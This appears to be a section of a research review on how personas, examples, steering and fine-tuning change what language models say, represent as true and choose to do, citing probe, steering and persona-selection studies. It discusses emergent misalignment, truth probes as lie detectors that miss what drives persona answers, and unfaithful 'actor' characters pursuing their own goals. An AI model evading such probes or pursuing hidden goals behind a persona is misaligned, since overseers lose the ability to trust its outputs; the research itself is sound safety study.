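The Bayesian account treats a model's answers as evidence of its persona. But a model that says the Earth orbits the Sun may say the Sun orbits the Earth when it plays Aristotle, and the new answer doesn't show whether its knowledge of astronomy has changed. Examples and steering could alter what a model says, what it represents as true, and what it chooses to do.

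Questionnaires and interviews measure only what the model says. Better questions can't solve this problem, because a model can base its answer on anything in the prompt, as *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out. Researchers therefore look for a representation of truth in the activations, and they study actions by giving the model decisions to make, such as how much risk to take in a game.

### Reading truth from activations

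A truth probe is a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. They recorded the activation at the last token of each statement and fitted the probe so that true statements scored high and false ones low. To compare models, they rescaled the scores:

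calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

For example, if false statements average −2 and true ones average 3, a statement that scores −1 has a calibrated score of 0.2, a fifth of the way from false to true.

A probe that sorts such statements correctly may be partly tracking plausibility rather than truth, since true statements tend to be more plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is serious for outdated beliefs because many of them still sound reasonable. As with any probe, success also does not show that the network uses the information.

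In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's work on languages that can describe their own truth, and shows that no probe can be right about every statement. A probe must be wrong about "The probe rates this sentence as false", whether it rates that sentence true or false. This does not settle how well a probe can do on ordinary facts.

### Characters with outdated beliefs

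Sturgeon and colleagues studied 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Ada Lovelace, and five were typical figures, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they prepared 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an aether, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference in how their scores change should reflect the character's beliefs and not whether the statements are true.

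A system prompt describing the character made Llama 3.3 70B identify as that character in every answer. With 32 biographical examples, it did so only half the time. The rate was 80–100% for famous characters and zero for some obscure ones.

Neither the prompt nor the examples changed the truth scores much. In Qwen3-8B, both methods raised the calibrated scores of the character's beliefs by 0.033 relative to the matched falsehoods. In Llama, the probe's log-odds shifted in favour of those beliefs by 0.86 with the prompt and 0.46 with the examples, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4 and 1.6, but the beliefs still scored close to ordinary falsehoods. The result for the examples is weaker, because Llama had taken on the character in only half of its answers.

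Sturgeon and colleagues also changed the models by training, either fine-tuning them on 300 in-character answers or using Open Character Training. This method teaches a model to prefer in-character answers to its own, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they trained models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment.

To test commitment, the researchers had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The last two columns are for Llama.

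| Training | Shift in truth score, Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in truth score, Qwen3-8B | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 0.09 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 82% |

Under pressure, the models trained on answers in character stood by 65% of the true statements that the character would have believed, so they were not simply giving in. They often withdrew a false belief while still speaking as the character. Models given a persona through a prompt or examples stood by the persona's false beliefs even less often.

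The misaligned Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, yet its truth scores shifted the most. The largest shifts were for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, while scores for neutral falsehoods barely changed. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model's picture of the world.

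The table's scores are not fully comparable across methods. The misaligned models were tested on different statements, including some moral claims, and their truth scores in the table come from the two categories that shifted most. The scores for Open Character Training are relative to matched falsehoods, while those for the other methods compare the same statements before and after training. The ranking of the methods also depends on the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model because training can rotate the truth direction. With Qwen's original probe, training on answers in character produced a larger relative shift than Open Character Training (0.089 versus 0.050).

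Still, the small effect of prompts and examples is consistent with the Bayesian account, in which p(c|x) is the probability that the speaker is, for example, Darwin. That probability can be close to 1, and the model can predict Darwin's answers well, while it still represents the aether as a mistake. The contrast between kinds of training is harder to explain on this account. If both kinds only made a persona more probable, we would not expect the larger change in truth scores to occur in the misaligned model, which rarely showed its persona.

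### A probe that follows the persona

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, had Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models said 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth-probe readings also shifted towards "true".

One might conclude that the persona changed what the models represented as true and that this changed their answers. Ghosh tested the second step by removing the truth directions from the activations. For a direction u of length 1, the standard edit is

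new v = v − (v·u)·u

after which the activation has no component along u. If the scholar's answers depended on that component, they should revert to modern ones. But the persona's effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. If a persona raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, a reduction of 13% would still leave 52 of the 60 points.

A probe at the token where the model gives its answer correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident about these effects but less sure of the mechanism. The edit could have missed a non-linear representation of truth.

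Ghosh found that probes follow the persona, which seems to conflict with the small shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues measured under a system prompt. The disagreement may partly be about the size of the shift, since the readings moved towards the persona's beliefs in both studies. Ghosh's 41% to 89% describes what the models said, so the shift in their truth readings could be much smaller.

Which token the probe reads may also matter. Sturgeon and colleagues probed the end of the statement, before the model began to reply. A probe at the answer token, where the model is about to call the statement true or false, may partly detect the coming answer. Lampinen and colleagues, whose truth probe reversed during some conversations, also applied it to answers. A model playing a Victorian could represent a claim about the aether as false while reading it, then represent "true" as the reply a Victorian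 would give.

Sturgeon and colleagues found a possible basis for such a reply. A second linear probe was 95% accurate at distinguishing falsehoods a character would believe from those the character would reject. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). If answers in character depend on this second direction, removing the truth directions should preserve most of the persona's effect, as Ghosh found. Removing the second direction instead would test this explanation.

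The truth probe may depend on personas. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) argues that models group speakers who tend to be truthful, and that a probe detects whether the model has inferred such a speaker. In an experiment with equations written by four artificial agents, a probe for truthful answers worked better when the training data contained such a group. On this view, changing the persona could shift the probe's readings even if the model's stored facts stayed the same.

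Whichever explanation is right, a persona's false answers seem to depend little on the truth direction, so a lie detector that measures only this direction could miss what produces them.

### The same vector in a questionnaire and a game

A model's description of its own character may be as weakly connected to its choices. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this by applying the same steering vectors to four models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, as they answered questionnaires and played games of risk.

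One questionnaire covers broad personality traits, and the other asks directly about risky activities. In the Columbia Card Task, the player decides how many cards to turn over, knowing that some lose points. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. Kocielnik and colleagues steered the same layers at the same strength for the questionnaires and the games, but ran them in separate conversations so that a model could not choose a risky move merely to match an earlier answer.

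They made the vectors in nine ways, from four kinds of source. Some came from descriptions of a risk-taking person or from personality profiles that never mention risk. Others came from instructions to take risks in a particular game, or from the contrast between situations in which the model itself tended to make riskier and safer choices. For each vector, they measured the difference between adding and subtracting it. They then divided this by the standard deviation of the same difference for random vectors, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 such units from the random average. These are the median effects:

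| Source of the vector | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions for a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of the 40 game tests. They made the models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks in the games. Stronger steering did not remove this difference. One of these vectors came from the persona vector method of Chen and colleagues.

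These figures are hard to reconcile with a single belief that controls both outcomes. If a vector could affect the games and questionnaires only by changing one variable, such as "this speaker takes risks", every vector would have the same ratio between its two effects. But for vectors from the model's own choices, the median effect on the games is about 23 times the median effect on the questionnaires. For vectors from personality profiles, the effect on the questionnaires is about 22 times larger than on the games.

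Vectors from game instructions appear to affect both outcomes, but much of their effect on the games came from cues such as a preference for larger quantities. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for these cues and for task wording, only 32% of the effect remained. But vectors that moved one outcome kept 92% to 102% of their effect after they removed the directions that moved the other. The two groups of directions are also nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence that they are separate, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

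Kocielnik and colleagues added two vectors to the model, one that changed its choices in games and one that changed its answers to questionnaires. The choices and answers shifted in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the questionnaire vector, the model reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one in 77% of cases.

The vectors from the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they may not capture a general willingness to take risks. A vector from the card game may represent little more than "turn over more cards". These models may have no general attitude to risk for a vector to represent. People's risk-taking also varies from one area of life to another.

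The gap may be smaller for traits where the behaviour that matters is the text a model writes. For example, Lu and colleagues found that steering towards the Assistant made models less likely to comply with harmful requests, and Vetter and colleagues used steering to produce harmful advice.

The statements that Bigelow and colleagues used are closer to the questionnaires. They asked the model whether it would say something, and they derived the steering vectors from answers to the same kind of question. A model that endorses "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want" describes itself as ruthless, but it may not deceive anyone in a negotiation. The formula could hold for negotiations too, with different values of a, b, γ and α. But those values would have to be estimated from the model's choices, and the results for risk give no reason to expect that the value of a from a questionnaire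 would apply there.

The same doubt applies to in-context examples. Kocielnik and colleagues did not test them, but they found a similar ordering of methods when they used prompts instead of steering, so the gap is not limited to steering. A model also may not describe itself by examining whatever produces its choices. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of experiments on whether models can detect concepts that researchers insert into their activations, and concluded that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection.

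### Role-play or a change of persona

These results may mean that the examples only prompt the assistant to role-play. It would knowingly play the psychopath or the Victorian, and stop when someone asked a serious question. Sturgeon and colleagues' findings on prompts and examples support this role-play view of dialogue models, which they trace to 2023 work by Shanahan and colleagues.

Bayes' rule shows why more examples of the same kind can't distinguish a real character from a performance of one. Suppose a prompt contains a psychopath's answers to a questionnaire. A psychopath and an assistant playing one would give the same answers, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. If the model initially considers the performance 20 times as probable as the real psychopath, the odds are still 20 to 1 after 128 examples. The model's probability of giving the matching answer can approach 1 while the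 probability it assigns to an actual psychopath never rises above 1/21, or about 0.05. Only evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other can change the odds, such as the response to a challenge to the character's beliefs or to a choice with something at stake.

Context can also change what an example implies. Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, but Marks and colleagues report that this does not happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Insecure code written unasked suggests that the programmer may be malicious, but the same code is much weaker evidence of malice when it was requested, because the programmer may only be following instructions.

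Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is one reply to the role-play reading. It treats the Assistant as another character the network simulates, so on this view there is no performer who stops acting when the usual persona returns. When the network plays a psychopath, it predicts a different speaker, either a psychopath or an assistant pretending to be one. Marks and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' finding that prompts, examples and training all move activations along the same persona vectors, which suggests that all three select among characters.

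There is still a difference between acting and being in this model, because one simulated character can play another. Marks and colleagues call the character playing the part an actor. They distinguish faithful actors, who never distort the part, from unfaithful actors, who change it to serve their own goals. A faithful actor is as dangerous to a user while playing a psychopath as the real character would be.

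They leave open whether anything in the network besides its characters has goals. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that chooses which character to run and could favour some outcomes over others.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the Assistant's preferences can influence text outside its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless problem about dice and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. It completed the toss with the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A pure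 simulator of the user would have no reason to prefer either outcome, but Marks and colleagues do not think such observations decide between the views.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a more direct test. The experimenters told the model that "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". If the model simply predicts what Qwen3 would do, it should act as though X were true. After fine-tuning on documents that contained this information, it did so to a moderate degree for harmless beliefs, and much less for beliefs that would harm the user. When the information was only in the prompt, the model did not act on X at all. Both versions described X as false, so that description alone can't explain why only training had an effect.
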